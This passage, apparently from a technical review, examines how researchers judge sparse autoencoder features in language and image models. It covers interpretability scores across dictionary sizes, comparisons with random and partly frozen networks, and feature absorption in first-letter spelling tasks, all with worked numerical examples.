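The label is equally wrong in both cases. The correct label, "dogs", would score 100% on either test, so getting the scale right raises the score by only 2.5 percentage points when the passages are random. In a test with ten silent passages, that is half a wrong answer on average.

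This affects comparisons between dictionary sizes. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for all animals, and a larger one has separate features for animals such as dogs, cats and horses. If the explainer labels each narrow feature "animals", the narrow features will all score about 97.5%, compared with 100% for the broad one. A researcher might conclude from these scores that the narrow features are as well understood as the broad one, even though nobody has worked out what distinguishes the narrow features from one another. Cunningham and colleagues tested each label on a mix of strongly activating and random text, so their flat scores may partly reflect this problem.

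Random passages can even give larger dictionaries an advantage. Zhang and Wang consider a test that uses only random inputs. Their hypothetical feature for Socrates and Los Angeles fires on about 0.01% of tokens, so there is a 90% chance that it never fires in a sample of 1,000 random tokens. In that case, a scorer that always predicts that the feature won't fire is right every time, whatever the label. Features in larger dictionaries tend to fire less often, so plain accuracy on random text would rise with dictionary size even if the labels got no better.

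Near misses would expose the error in the dog feature's label, but they wouldn't identify a best scale. Once all the labels are correct, features for animals, dogs and poodles can each score 100%, so the score, like intruder detection, gives no reason to prefer one scale. The score can peak at a particular scale only if labels become harder to write or apply when features are very broad or very narrow. That may well happen, but then the peak depends on the skill of the explainer and scorer, and a better language model could move it.

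### Falling sensitivity in wider dictionaries

Tian and colleagues' test for missed texts doesn't depend on labels, so it avoids this problem. It measures a feature's sensitivity, which is the share of the similar texts that make the feature fire. Tian and colleagues also used the test to compare dictionary sizes in 29 SAEs for one layer of a Gemma 2 model. The SAEs had between about 65,000 and 1 million features.

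Average sensitivity, the share of the similar texts on which a feature fired, was 0.92 to 0.94 for the smallest of these dictionaries and 0.85 to 0.87 for the largest. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for how often features fire. At any given size, SAEs with more active features per token had slightly higher sensitivity.

They found the same decline in smaller SAEs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features, for Gemma 2 and Pythia-160M. To keep sparsity from affecting the comparison, they chose SAEs with an L0 as close to 80 as possible. Sensitivity fell with size for all seven types of SAE, including the Matryoshka SAE, which learns smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones and was designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries.

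The averages leave out features that are rare or that stop firing on shortened text. The share of sampled features left out grows with the dictionary, from 51% at the smallest size to 79% at the largest. Nobody tested the excluded features, but they are probably harder to trigger reliably, so the true decline may be steeper.

A drop in sensitivity could come from feature absorption, as when a "math" feature doesn't fire on algebra. The feature then has gaps that don't match any sensible category, which is a real defect. The drop could also occur because the feature follows a distinction that the language model's new texts don't preserve. For example, if a feature fires only on "the" in topology, the model might write texts that use "the" in other branches of mathematics, and the feature would correctly not fire on them.

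Tian and colleagues' human ratings aren't enough to fully distinguish between these explanations. The raters mostly saw no difference between the texts that failed to trigger a feature and the examples that did, but the network might still represent a difference. Either way, wider dictionaries have more features whose boundaries people find hard to predict, so they are less interpretable by this measure.

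Sensitivity falls as dictionary size increases, so maximizing it would mean choosing the smallest dictionary, while automated interpretability scores stay flat or rise slightly. Among the features of one SAE with about a million features, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.24. A researcher could combine them in a weighted sum to get a curve with a peak, but the position of the peak would depend on the weights, and nothing about the network determines them.

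### Matching features to a list of concepts

The best evidence for a middle size comes from Klotz and colleagues, who compared SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features for two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. They used photographs of birds, which people had annotated with 312 attributes such as wing color or breast pattern, and photographs of everyday scenes labeled with 80 kinds of object.

They started by recording, for every image, whether each feature fired and whether each concept was present. The match between a feature and a concept is the F1 score:

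F1 = 2 × (images with both) / (images with the concept + images where the feature fires)

F1 is 1 if the feature fires on exactly the images that show the concept, and 0 if there is no overlap.

The simplest method takes the single best feature for each concept. Because a larger dictionary may have split a concept into parts, Klotz and colleagues also let up to three features represent it together. They pick the best feature, set aside the images it covers, and look for the feature that best covers the rest, stopping early if another feature wouldn't improve the match. The group counts as active if any feature in it fires. When picking features, they penalize false alarms more than misses, since other features in the group can make up for the misses.

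Suppose ten images show a striped belly, and three features respond to them as follows:

| Feature | Fires on striped bellies | Fires on other images | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | the other 4 | 1 | 0.53 |
| C | all 10 | 10 | 0.67 |

The best single feature is A, which fires on six of the ten striped bellies. With those six set aside, B covers the other four with one false alarm, while C covers them with many more. A and B together fire on all ten striped bellies and one other image, so the pair has an F1 of 0.95 even though no single feature represents striped bellies.

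A large dictionary also has more chances to match a concept by luck. If a random feature had a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting some concept fairly well, a dictionary of 128 such features would have a 12% chance of containing at least one good fit, and a dictionary of 4,096 a 98% chance. Klotz and colleagues measured this effect by scoring an untrained SAE, with random weights, at each size. The score rose steadily with size, so they subtracted it from the trained SAE's score.

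The correction is sensible, but it may be too strong. Chance matches raise a good dictionary's score less than a random one's, because a random feature helps only if it beats the best trained one. Suppose a trained SAE's matching score is 0.40 at two sizes, while the untrained score rises from 0.10 at the smaller size to 0.20 at the larger. The corrected score falls from 0.30 to 0.20, although the trained features match the concepts equally well at both sizes. Some of the decline at large sizes could therefore come from the subtraction itself.

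A match can also be misleading because concepts often occur together. The top four images for one feature that matched "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs so that only one thing changed. They made 2,933 usable pairs of bird images in which one attribute replaced another, such as a spotted breast for a plain one, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed.

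The perturbation score measures whether the matched features respond to the edit. For each pair, the response of a group of features is 1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if the edit switches it off, and 0 if nothing changes. The score compares the average responses for the concept that was added and the one that was removed:

perturbation score = average response for the added concept − average response for the removed concept

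Suppose 100 edits replace a plain breast with a spotted one. The features for "spotted" switch on in 60 cases and off in 5, an average of 0.55. The features for "plain" switch off in 50 cases and on in 10, an average of −0.40. The score is 0.55 − (−0.40) = 0.95, out of a possible 2. When an edit only removes an object, the first average counts as zero and the maximum is 1.

The next table shows how scores for the CLIP SAEs changed with dictionary size, using groups of up to three features and the correction for luck in the matching scores.

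| SAE type | Birds: matching | Birds: perturbation | Objects: perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | peaks at 512 | much like matching | falls at the larger sizes |
| Matryoshka | peaks at 256 | much like matching | peaks at 2,048, then levels off |
| TopK | peaks at 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls at the larger sizes |
| JumpReLU | still rising at 4,096 | roughly level | falls only at 4,096 |

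Matching scores for objects rose with dictionary size for all four types and mostly leveled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. So larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes offer the best trade-off.

A peak at moderate dictionary sizes is much closer to what the criterion requires than a flat or steadily rising curve. It is also a good reason to avoid very large dictionaries when the aim is to find features for a known list of concepts. But the peak fell anywhere from 256 to 2,048 features, depending on the type of SAE and the images, and in some cases there was no peak. The results also depended on the network. With DINOv2, the perturbation scores fell less at large sizes, and for Matryoshka SAEs on birds they were highest at the largest sizes.

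The best dictionary size can also depend on whether the researcher counts splitting a concept across several features as a fault. For JumpReLU SAEs on CLIP's bird images, the matching score rose with size when groups of three features could represent a concept, but slowly fell when each concept had to have a single feature.

At least one of the peaks may have little to do with human concepts. On the bird images, the matching scores of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs peaked at smaller dictionary sizes than the other types' did. These two types also became worse at reconstructing activations they hadn't seen in training as the dictionary grew. Klotz and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the SAEs had learned quirks of a limited set of training images. More training images might move those peaks to larger sizes, and in this case reconstruction error alone would have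 been enough reason to avoid the largest dictionaries.

The list of concepts affects which features count as interpretable. When the researchers looked for features matching "orange upperparts", they found four orange birds, but three had the orange on their underparts. A feature for orange birds is easy to understand, but it scores poorly because the annotators recorded the color of each part separately. If they had recorded only "orange", the same feature would have scored well. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and detail of the annotations limit the scores, and that features with no match may still matter to the network.

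The best size depends on the images as well as on the list, so a longer list doesn't always favor a larger dictionary. The bird images have about four times as many concepts as the scenes, but two of the four types of SAE reached their best matching score with a smaller dictionary on the birds than on the scenes. Klotz and colleagues suggest that the scenes need more features because they are visually more complex.

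Human annotations also influenced the sparsity of these SAEs. All types except JumpReLU had 32 active features per image, because bird images average about 32 annotated attributes. In a separate test of TopK SAEs with 1,024 features, 16 or 32 active features gave the best balance between matching and perturbation scores. Testing against the same bird annotations might favor about that number, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because 32 also gave the best perturbation score for the scenes, which usually have far fewer labeled objects.

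A high perturbation score doesn't show that the network uses a feature. The score measures whether the feature responds to edits of the image, but not whether changing the feature inside the network would change the network's output. Klotz and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about which dictionary best tracks a list of human concepts, and the network's own units could be at a different scale.

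### An ideal number of concepts

Zhang and Wang describe the problem of scale more formally, using a set of concepts that an explanation should cover and a set of learned features meant to represent them. Ideally, the concepts and features correspond one to one, which is possible only if the number of features, m, equals the appropriate number of concepts for the layer, n_ideal.

If the number of features, m, is smaller than the number of concepts, n_ideal, some concepts have no feature or some features have to cover several concepts. With four features for six concepts, for example, the dictionary can leave out two concepts or make some of its features polysemantic. If m is larger than n_ideal, the extra features either never fire in a meaningful way or duplicate other features. With eight features for six concepts, two features are dead or redundant.

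A single SAE can show signs that its dictionary is too small (polysemantic features) and signs that it is too large (dead or duplicate features), which makes it hard to use these signs to find the right size. Zhang and Wang found that the features contributing most to the activations tended to be both less monosemantic and more redundant than the rest. A dictionary can't be both too small and too large, so these signs must partly reflect how SAEs train, not just how many features they have.

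The harder problem is deciding what n_ideal is. Suppose the relevant concepts cover 10 kinds of animal with 20 breeds each. The number of concepts is 1 if "animal" is enough, 10 if the explanation should distinguish dogs from horses, 200 if it should distinguish poodles from beagles, and 211 if all three levels count. Each number gives a different ideal dictionary, and people can understand the features in all of them.

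If the researcher states the level of detail, as Zhang and Wang's criterion for monosemanticity requires, n_ideal follows from that choice. Interpretability can then help check whether a dictionary has the features the researcher wanted, but it can't determine which level of detail to want. An annotated list also fixes n_ideal, but the annotators chose the level of detail in advance.

The number could instead be a fact about the network, such as how many units of its own it has at a given layer. Zhang and Wang think it is possible in principle to recover the true set of concepts for a real language model, but only if the SAE's width is close to the true number of concepts and its features are at a level of detail that people can verify. They consider both conditions hard to confirm for any given SAE. The width condition is circular for choosing a dictionary size, because it requires already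 knowing roughly the right size. The detail condition assumes that the network divides things up in a way people can check. If it doesn't, the most interpretable dictionary could be the wrong size.

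## Whether the scores can tell learned structure from random structure

Choosing a dictionary size by interpretability score assumes that a high score reflects something the network has learned. But a score could be high because text contains patterns that almost any network would pass on, or because a language model can find a plausible label for almost anything. Researchers check for this with null models, which are random or untrained systems. If a null model scores as high as the real one, a high score isn't evidence of learned structure.

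### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found locations in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. It tested each location separately without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, 1,000 tests on noise will give about 50 positive results.

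*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a version of BERT with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the network's activations could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests wouldn't remove this kind of result, because the effect is real. Reviews contain words like "awful", and a random network passes on some information about which words it received. Better-than-chance accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to detect sentiment. Researchers have to compare the trained network with random networks as well as with chance.

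A standard way to make this comparison is to score several random networks and calculate a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If a trained network outscores all 19 random ones, p is 1/20 = 0.05. If four of the 19 score at least as high, p is 5/20 = 0.25, so the trained network's score is unremarkable.

Which null model is appropriate depends on the question. An interpretability score involves a network, an SAE and a set of directions to interpret, and researchers can randomize any of them:

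| What is random | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| The network's weights, with an SAE trained on the result | The score doesn't require a network that has learned anything |
| Part of the SAE, with a trained network | The score doesn't require the SAE to learn that part |
| The direction, in a trained network without an SAE | The score doesn't depend on finding special directions |

### Random directions in trained networks

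In an early test of this kind, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared single neurons with random directions, meaning random weighted sums of neurons. In a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, the images that most activated a neuron often had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom. The images that most activated a random direction also had something in common, such as a loop at the lower left. The results were similar for AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. The researchers concluded that neurons were no better than random directions for inspecting what a network represents.

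They judged the images by eye and looked only at the strongest examples, so any shared property could count as a meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues later got a similar result for BERT with annotators who didn't know which sets came from neurons.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, came to the opposite conclusion with a stricter test. They started from a fixed list of 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, textures and colors, and a collection of images in which people had marked where most of these appear. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then compared these regions with the regions for each concept:

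overlap score = area in both regions / area in at least one region

If both regions cover 100 pixels and share 20, the score is 20/180 ≈ 0.11. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels need to share only about 8, but other thresholds gave the same ranking of networks.

They applied the test to 256 neurons in a late layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, before and after randomly rotating the layer's activations. A rotation replaces each neuron with a mixture of all 256 but loses no information, so if the next layer first reverses it, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version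 of the study, reports a significant drop in two networks, one trained on scenes and the other on objects.

The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. The strongest examples for a random direction may well have something in common, even if the direction doesn't match any concept on a list made in advance. Szegedy and colleagues' test was easier to pass because they could choose the label after seeing the images. Automated interpretability scores also use labels written after the fact, but the scorer then tests each label on new passages.

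Both comparisons used trained networks, so neither shows whether an untrained network could score as well. Bau and colleagues also followed a network through training and found that detectors for objects and parts of objects began to appear after about 10,000 steps. A score based on a fixed list of concepts can therefore reflect learning.

### Shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues worried that their features might reflect the training text more than the network. To test this, they shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer language model, which kept the values but destroyed their arrangement. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled network's activations.

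Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a period. Others, which the researchers couldn't make much sense of, fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as computer code. The researchers concluded that training had given the network's activations a richer structure than the text alone would provide.

This test favored the trained network, but the researchers relied on their own inspection and didn't report how many features were of each kind. They also noticed that the features differed in complexity. An interpretability score may miss that difference, since a label as simple as "the token 'file'" predicts firing almost perfectly.

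### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the comparison with automated scores and much larger networks. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on several versions of each:

- Trained: the ordinary model.
- Fully randomized: random numbers replace every weight, with the same average and spread as in the trained model's matrices.
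- Randomized except for embeddings: as above, but the model keeps its learned embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network.
- Untrained: the model as it was before its first training step.
- Noise control: the trained model, but with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token appears.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features and then scored them, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, which fits what Bricken and colleagues saw in their one-layer model. The gap narrowed as the models got larger. Samples of 100 features could hide small differences, so the results show that the scores were similar but not that they were identical.

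The noise control, which kept the trained weights but used meaningless input, scored near chance, while random weights with real text scored high. The scores therefore depended more on whether each token had a consistent vector than on whether the network had learned anything. Even a fully randomized model gives each token a fixed vector, which an SAE can learn to recognize.

Some features in the randomized models respond to a token regardless of its meaning. One feature's strongest examples were about the city of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and the comic-book character Tony Stark. Another, from an untrained model, fired on "trainers" whether the word meant coaches, simulators or shoes.

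The explainer's labels didn't always reflect this. Its label for the "Stark" feature was about people or entities with authority over something, which is wrong for at least the city. So a high average score doesn't mean every label was good, and simpler labels would have made some features easier to predict.

### How many tokens a feature responds to

Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to have more abstract features, and looked for a measure that would show it. They took each feature's strongest examples and calculated the share pᵢ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token i. The entropy of these shares measures how widely the activation is spread:

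entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A feature that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. Entropy therefore showed a difference between the trained and randomized models that the interpretability scores mostly had not.

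High entropy isn't a sign of learning on its own, because it was also high for the noise control, whose features fired on a jumble of tokens. The versions were easiest to tell apart when the researchers plotted entropy against interpretability for individual features of the 6.9-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Entropy and interpretability of its features |
|---|---|
| Noise control | High entropy and low scores |
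| Randomized | The more tokens a feature fired on, the lower its score tended to be |
| Trained | A weaker form of the same trend, but some features had high entropy and high scores |

Only the trained model clearly had features that fire on many different tokens and still have a good label. This supports the reply that averages hide the most interesting features. Two SAEs can have the same average score even if one has only token features and the other also has abstract ones. Heap and colleagues accept this. They claim only that the average score doesn't show whether SAEs find anything extra in trained networks.

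Entropy is also an imperfect measure of abstractness, as they acknowledge. A feature for "the" in writing about topology and a feature for every "the" both have an entropy of 0, but to represent the first, a network has to identify what the text is about. Larger dictionaries can contain many such features, so choosing a dictionary by its average entropy could count against fine distinctions that the network makes.

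### SAEs with parts frozen at random

Korznikov and colleagues left the network intact and randomized part of the SAE. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models in the ordinary way, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: each feature's direction stays at a random starting value.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
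- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what each feature responds to stay random, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The interpretability test used 200 features sampled from each SAE. GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each feature and used it to predict which of 100 passages would make the feature fire. Guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was 0.87 for the frozen SAEs and 0.90 for the fully trained ones. Chanin's threshold for a reliable difference between two runs is 0.016 with 1,000 features and would be about 0.036 with 200, so the 0.03 gap could be noise.

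The three restrictions had quite different effects, though. For BatchTopK SAEs, the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88, but with a frozen encoder only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The researchers also measured how much of the variation in the activations each SAE explained, how well its single best feature predicted a given concept, and how well its features could be used to edit facts. A successful edit might make the network place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2:

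| SAE | Variation explained | Concept prediction | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No frozen SAE matched the trained one on all three measures. The paper's headline figures for concept prediction (0.69 against 0.72) and fact editing (0.73 against 0.72) use whichever frozen version did best on each. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two measures. With only three training runs per SAE, the other 19 are weak evidence that frozen and trained SAEs were equally good.

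One objection is that the unfrozen parts could still learn. The interpretability score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder left the encoder free to learn, so they didn't randomize what the score measures. Freezing the encoder did randomize it, and the scores were clearly worse. Even so, 30% is a substantial share for random directions, and it fits the earlier finding that random directions in a trained network often seem meaningful.

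The soft-frozen decoder also leaves more room for learning than a similarity of 0.8 might suggest. Let r be the random starting direction and u any direction at right angles to it. The decoder can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

which has a similarity of 0.6 with u. In Gemma 2's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature therefore can't match a true direction exactly, except by extraordinary luck, but it can lean strongly toward one.

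Korznikov and colleagues have some evidence that this freedom isn't the main explanation. Raising the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the possible lean from 0.6 to about 0.31, but when they did this, the fact editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the concept prediction score from 0.66 to 0.64. The directions of an ordinary SAE also moved little early in training, yet after 5% of training the SAE already explained 80% of the variation, compared with 86% at the end. They suspect that the encoder mostly learns to choose useful combinations from a large stock of nearly random directions.

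Their experiment on artificial data avoids the problem of partial learning because the true features are known. Most types of SAE missed the great majority of those features. TopK did much better, but on Gemma 2 activations, frozen TopK SAEs were about as competitive with their trained version as frozen SAEs of other types were with theirs. The researchers therefore don't think TopK's advantage carries over to real networks. The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, unlike those of real text.

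The first version of the paper, from February 2026, concluded that current SAEs don't reliably decompose a network's internal mechanisms. The revised version more cautiously describes the findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. If a partly random SAE can score well, a good score isn't enough to establish that an SAE found the right features, but the fully trained SAE may still have found them.

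### Real structure in random networks

A feature from a random network can still have a true label. If it fires whenever the text contains "trainers", the SAE has correctly found a property of the text. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may faithfully describe the simple computation a random network performs.

They use a small derivation to show why a random network would keep this structure. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions, written as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths, most of them zero. A layer that multiplies the input by random weights W gives

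Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same, so the same features are active on the same inputs. An SAE can look for the new directions much as it would have looked for the old ones.

Real networks also have nonlinear steps, such as setting negative numbers to zero. In tests on artificial data, the outputs of a small random network with such a step could be rebuilt from few features even when its inputs were structureless noise. Random networks may therefore add some sparse structure and also preserve structure already in the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more for language models.

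How much structure a random network can pass on also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A rare concept in text often has its own rare word, but a chess idea like a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces at once) depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so a network has to compute more to represent it.

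The similar scores also don't show that token features in trained networks are artifacts. A trained language model needs to represent the current token, and its later layers may well use that information. To find out whether they do, researchers have to look at how a feature affects the output. Bricken and colleagues point out that their SAE had no access to the later part of the network during training, so any sensible effects a feature has on the output must come from the network. They had a language model use a feature's label, written from the texts that activate it, to predict which next tokens the feature makes more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

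Tests of a feature's effects also need null models. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* studies a small network that forecasts the volatility implied by option prices. The usual methods found five groups of features that matched known financial quantities and reappeared when the researchers trained new SAEs. The researchers then changed individual features and compared the effects with those of changing random features from the same SAE. Only one group, which tracks how far an option's strike price is from the market price, had a clearly larger effect, about 4.5 times the random baseline. The activations also contained the other quantities, but there was no sign that the network relied on those features more than on random ones.

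### What this means for dictionary size

For choosing a scale, it matters more whether the gap between the trained and random networks' scores changes with dictionary size than whether the trained network scores higher. If the gap were largest at one size, there would be a stronger case for choosing that size than for choosing the one with the highest score.

Heap and colleagues' data don't suggest such a size. They trained SAEs on the 160-million-parameter model with 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and the scores of the trained and random versions kept the same order at every size. For a 1-billion-parameter model, they also trained an SAE with only twice as many features as dimensions and four features active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse than their usual SAE, which has 64 times as many features as dimensions, but its interpretability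 scores were similar. The scores therefore changed little across a 32-fold difference in dictionary size, which fits the flat scores that Cunningham and colleagues found.

Other measures can rise with dictionary size for reasons unrelated to learning. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance, which would help explain why frozen SAEs predict concepts so well. Klotz and colleagues address this problem by subtracting an untrained SAE's score at each size, but such corrections aren't yet routine.

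Bau and colleagues did see a measure of interpretability level off with size, though they varied the width of the network rather than of an SAE. When they increased the number of neurons in a late layer from 256 to 768, the neurons detected many more concepts. Increasing it further to 1,024 or 2,048 did not add significantly more. They suggest that the network may have reached the limit of what it could separate, or that no further concepts were useful for its task. The fixed list of concepts could also have contributed to the levelling off, because a neuron that detected something outside the list wouldn't count.

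Token features are a particular problem for choosing a scale because they are easy to label and an SAE can get them from a random network. The largest Pythia model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and Heap and colleagues' SAEs for it have about 262,000 features, enough for five per token. Suppose token features score 0.95 on average and abstract features 0.75. A dictionary with 40% token features would then average 0.83, and one with 70% would average 0.89. The second would look more interpretable even if its abstract features were fewer and no clearer. Scoring the two kinds separately would reveal this, but the researcher would still have to decide how many of each a good dictionary should have.

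## Where human concepts and the network's own units come apart

A good label for a learned feature doesn't show that the network computes with the concept it names. A concept that people can name may correspond to several of the network's own units or to none, and a unit that people have no name for may strongly affect the output. A criterion based on labels favors dictionaries that match human categories, so either mismatch could result in the wrong choice of scale.

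### Words that start with S

Spelling is a good test case because a word's first letter is not in dispute. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2 a few examples of words with their first letters, then prompted it for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that looks for a single direction in the activations, and found the SAE feature that best matched the probe. No SAE detected first letters as well as the probes did.

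In one sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, the feature that best matched "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A different feature, for "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fired instead. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

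Setting the "short" feature to zero weakened the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than removing any other feature did. The effect disappeared when, before zeroing the feature, the researchers removed the part of its direction that lies along the probe's direction. They concluded that the "short" feature had absorbed "starts with S", and called this phenomenon "feature absorption".

The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose the network has two directions at right angles, p for "starts with S" and s for "short", each with strength 1 when present. Every "short" starts with S, so s never occurs without p. Chanin and colleagues consider SAEs with a general and a specific feature, where δ is the amount of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

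strength of the general feature = ReLU((p − δs) · x), direction p

strength of the specific feature = ReLU(s · x), direction s + δp

| Input | General feature | Specific feature | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another S word (p) | 1 | 0 | p |
| "short" (p + s) | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)p + (s + δp) = p + s |

The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, but the total strength on "short" is 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest when absorption is complete. This calculation assumes that the specific feature's direction can have a length greater than one. If every direction must have length one, the total falls only from 2 to 1.41, which is the same saving as for the "blue square" feature, instead of falling to 1.

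Unlike "blue square", absorption doesn't need an extra dictionary entry. There are two features with or without it, so training favors absorption even when the dictionary is exactly the right size. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations made from four features and an SAE with four entries. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature stopped firing wherever the specific one was present. If the general feature varied in strength, absorption was often partial, with the general feature still firing weakly.

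### Different sizes, same problem

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first collect all the features that noticeably help detect a letter, because a concept may reasonably be split among several, as in one SAE with separate features for capital L and lowercase l. They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these features. A word counts as absorbed if one feature affects the answer clearly more than any other and its direction has a similarity above 0.025 to the probe's.

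absorption rate = absorbed words / words that the probe classifies correctly

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma 2 and some they trained for Qwen2 and Llama 3.2. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Letting more features be active reduced it, but the letter features then fired on more words that start with other letters. They concluded that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE isn't enough to solve the problem.

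The similarity threshold is low. In Gemma 2's 2,304 dimensions, about one random direction in nine would pass it, so most of the evidence comes from the effect on the answer. But the measure misses cases where the general feature still fires weakly or where several features share the absorbed direction, so Chanin and colleagues think it underestimates absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2, because by then the model has copied the spelling information to the position where it gives its answer. Researchers still use the measure, for example to evaluate *Tree SAE* (2026), a design meant to learn hierarchies of features.

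An interpretability score can easily miss absorption, because the passages used for scoring will rarely contain "short". The label "starts with S" can therefore score well even though the feature has gaps that nobody would guess from the label.

### Is "starts with S" one unit?

Chanin and colleagues treat absorption as a failure of the SAE. Their experiment with artificial data supports this, because they built the general feature into the data and the SAE still broke it up. The test on "short" also supports it, because the "short" feature affected spelling through the same direction the probe had found for S words in general. This suggests that later layers process "short" like other S words.

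But the mistake could also be expecting "starts with S" to be one unit. People chose the category in advance and trained the probe to find it, and the prompts forced the model to use first letters. In ordinary text, grouping all S words may not help a model much, and the model may represent spelling as one of many properties of each word. The detailed test also covered only one word.

The line between absorption and acceptable splitting also depends partly on human categories. Chanin and colleagues accept separate features for capital L and lowercase l because both are easy to identify. A feature for "starts with S, except 'short'" seems like a defect because the exception looks arbitrary to people. But if a network treated some words differently for reasons nobody had noticed, its features could look just as arbitrary.

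For "short", the evidence suggests that the SAE is at fault, since the network used the shared direction. Showing this required an intervention on the network, because the labels "starts with S" and "short" sound equally reasonable either way.

### Concepts that combine several features

Some human concepts may correspond to several units even if the SAE works perfectly. Chanin built this possibility into the artificial data for his 2026 audit of SAE benchmarks. He assumed that many concepts match a single feature but that others are logical combinations of features. For example, "is the letter L" might be "is capital L or is lowercase l".

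His data contained 16,384 known features. He wrote 92 yes-or-no questions about them, some about a single feature and others about combinations such as "(feature 12 and feature 123) or feature 1,037". A classifier answered each question using only the best 1, 4 or 16 features of an SAE. Chanin then calculated the rank correlation between its accuracy and how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. These are the results for features common enough that he expected the SAEs to learn them:

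| Question | 1 SAE feature | 4 SAE features | 16 SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one true feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| About a combination | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

For combinations, accuracy with 16 SAE features was a good guide to the quality of the SAE, but accuracy with only one was a fairly poor guide. For single features, using 16 made the questions so easy that nearly every SAE scored above 99%, and the scores differed little.

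Scoring dictionaries by their best single feature for each concept can rank the wrong dictionary higher. Suppose a network has separate units for capital L and lowercase l, and 80 of 100 tokens that start with the letter have it in lowercase. A dictionary with the two correct units has a best F1 score of 2 × 80 / (100 + 80) ≈ 0.89 for "starts with L". A coarser dictionary that merges the units scores 1. Letting several features represent a concept, as Klotz and colleagues do, raises the first score to 1, but then the two dictionaries tie.

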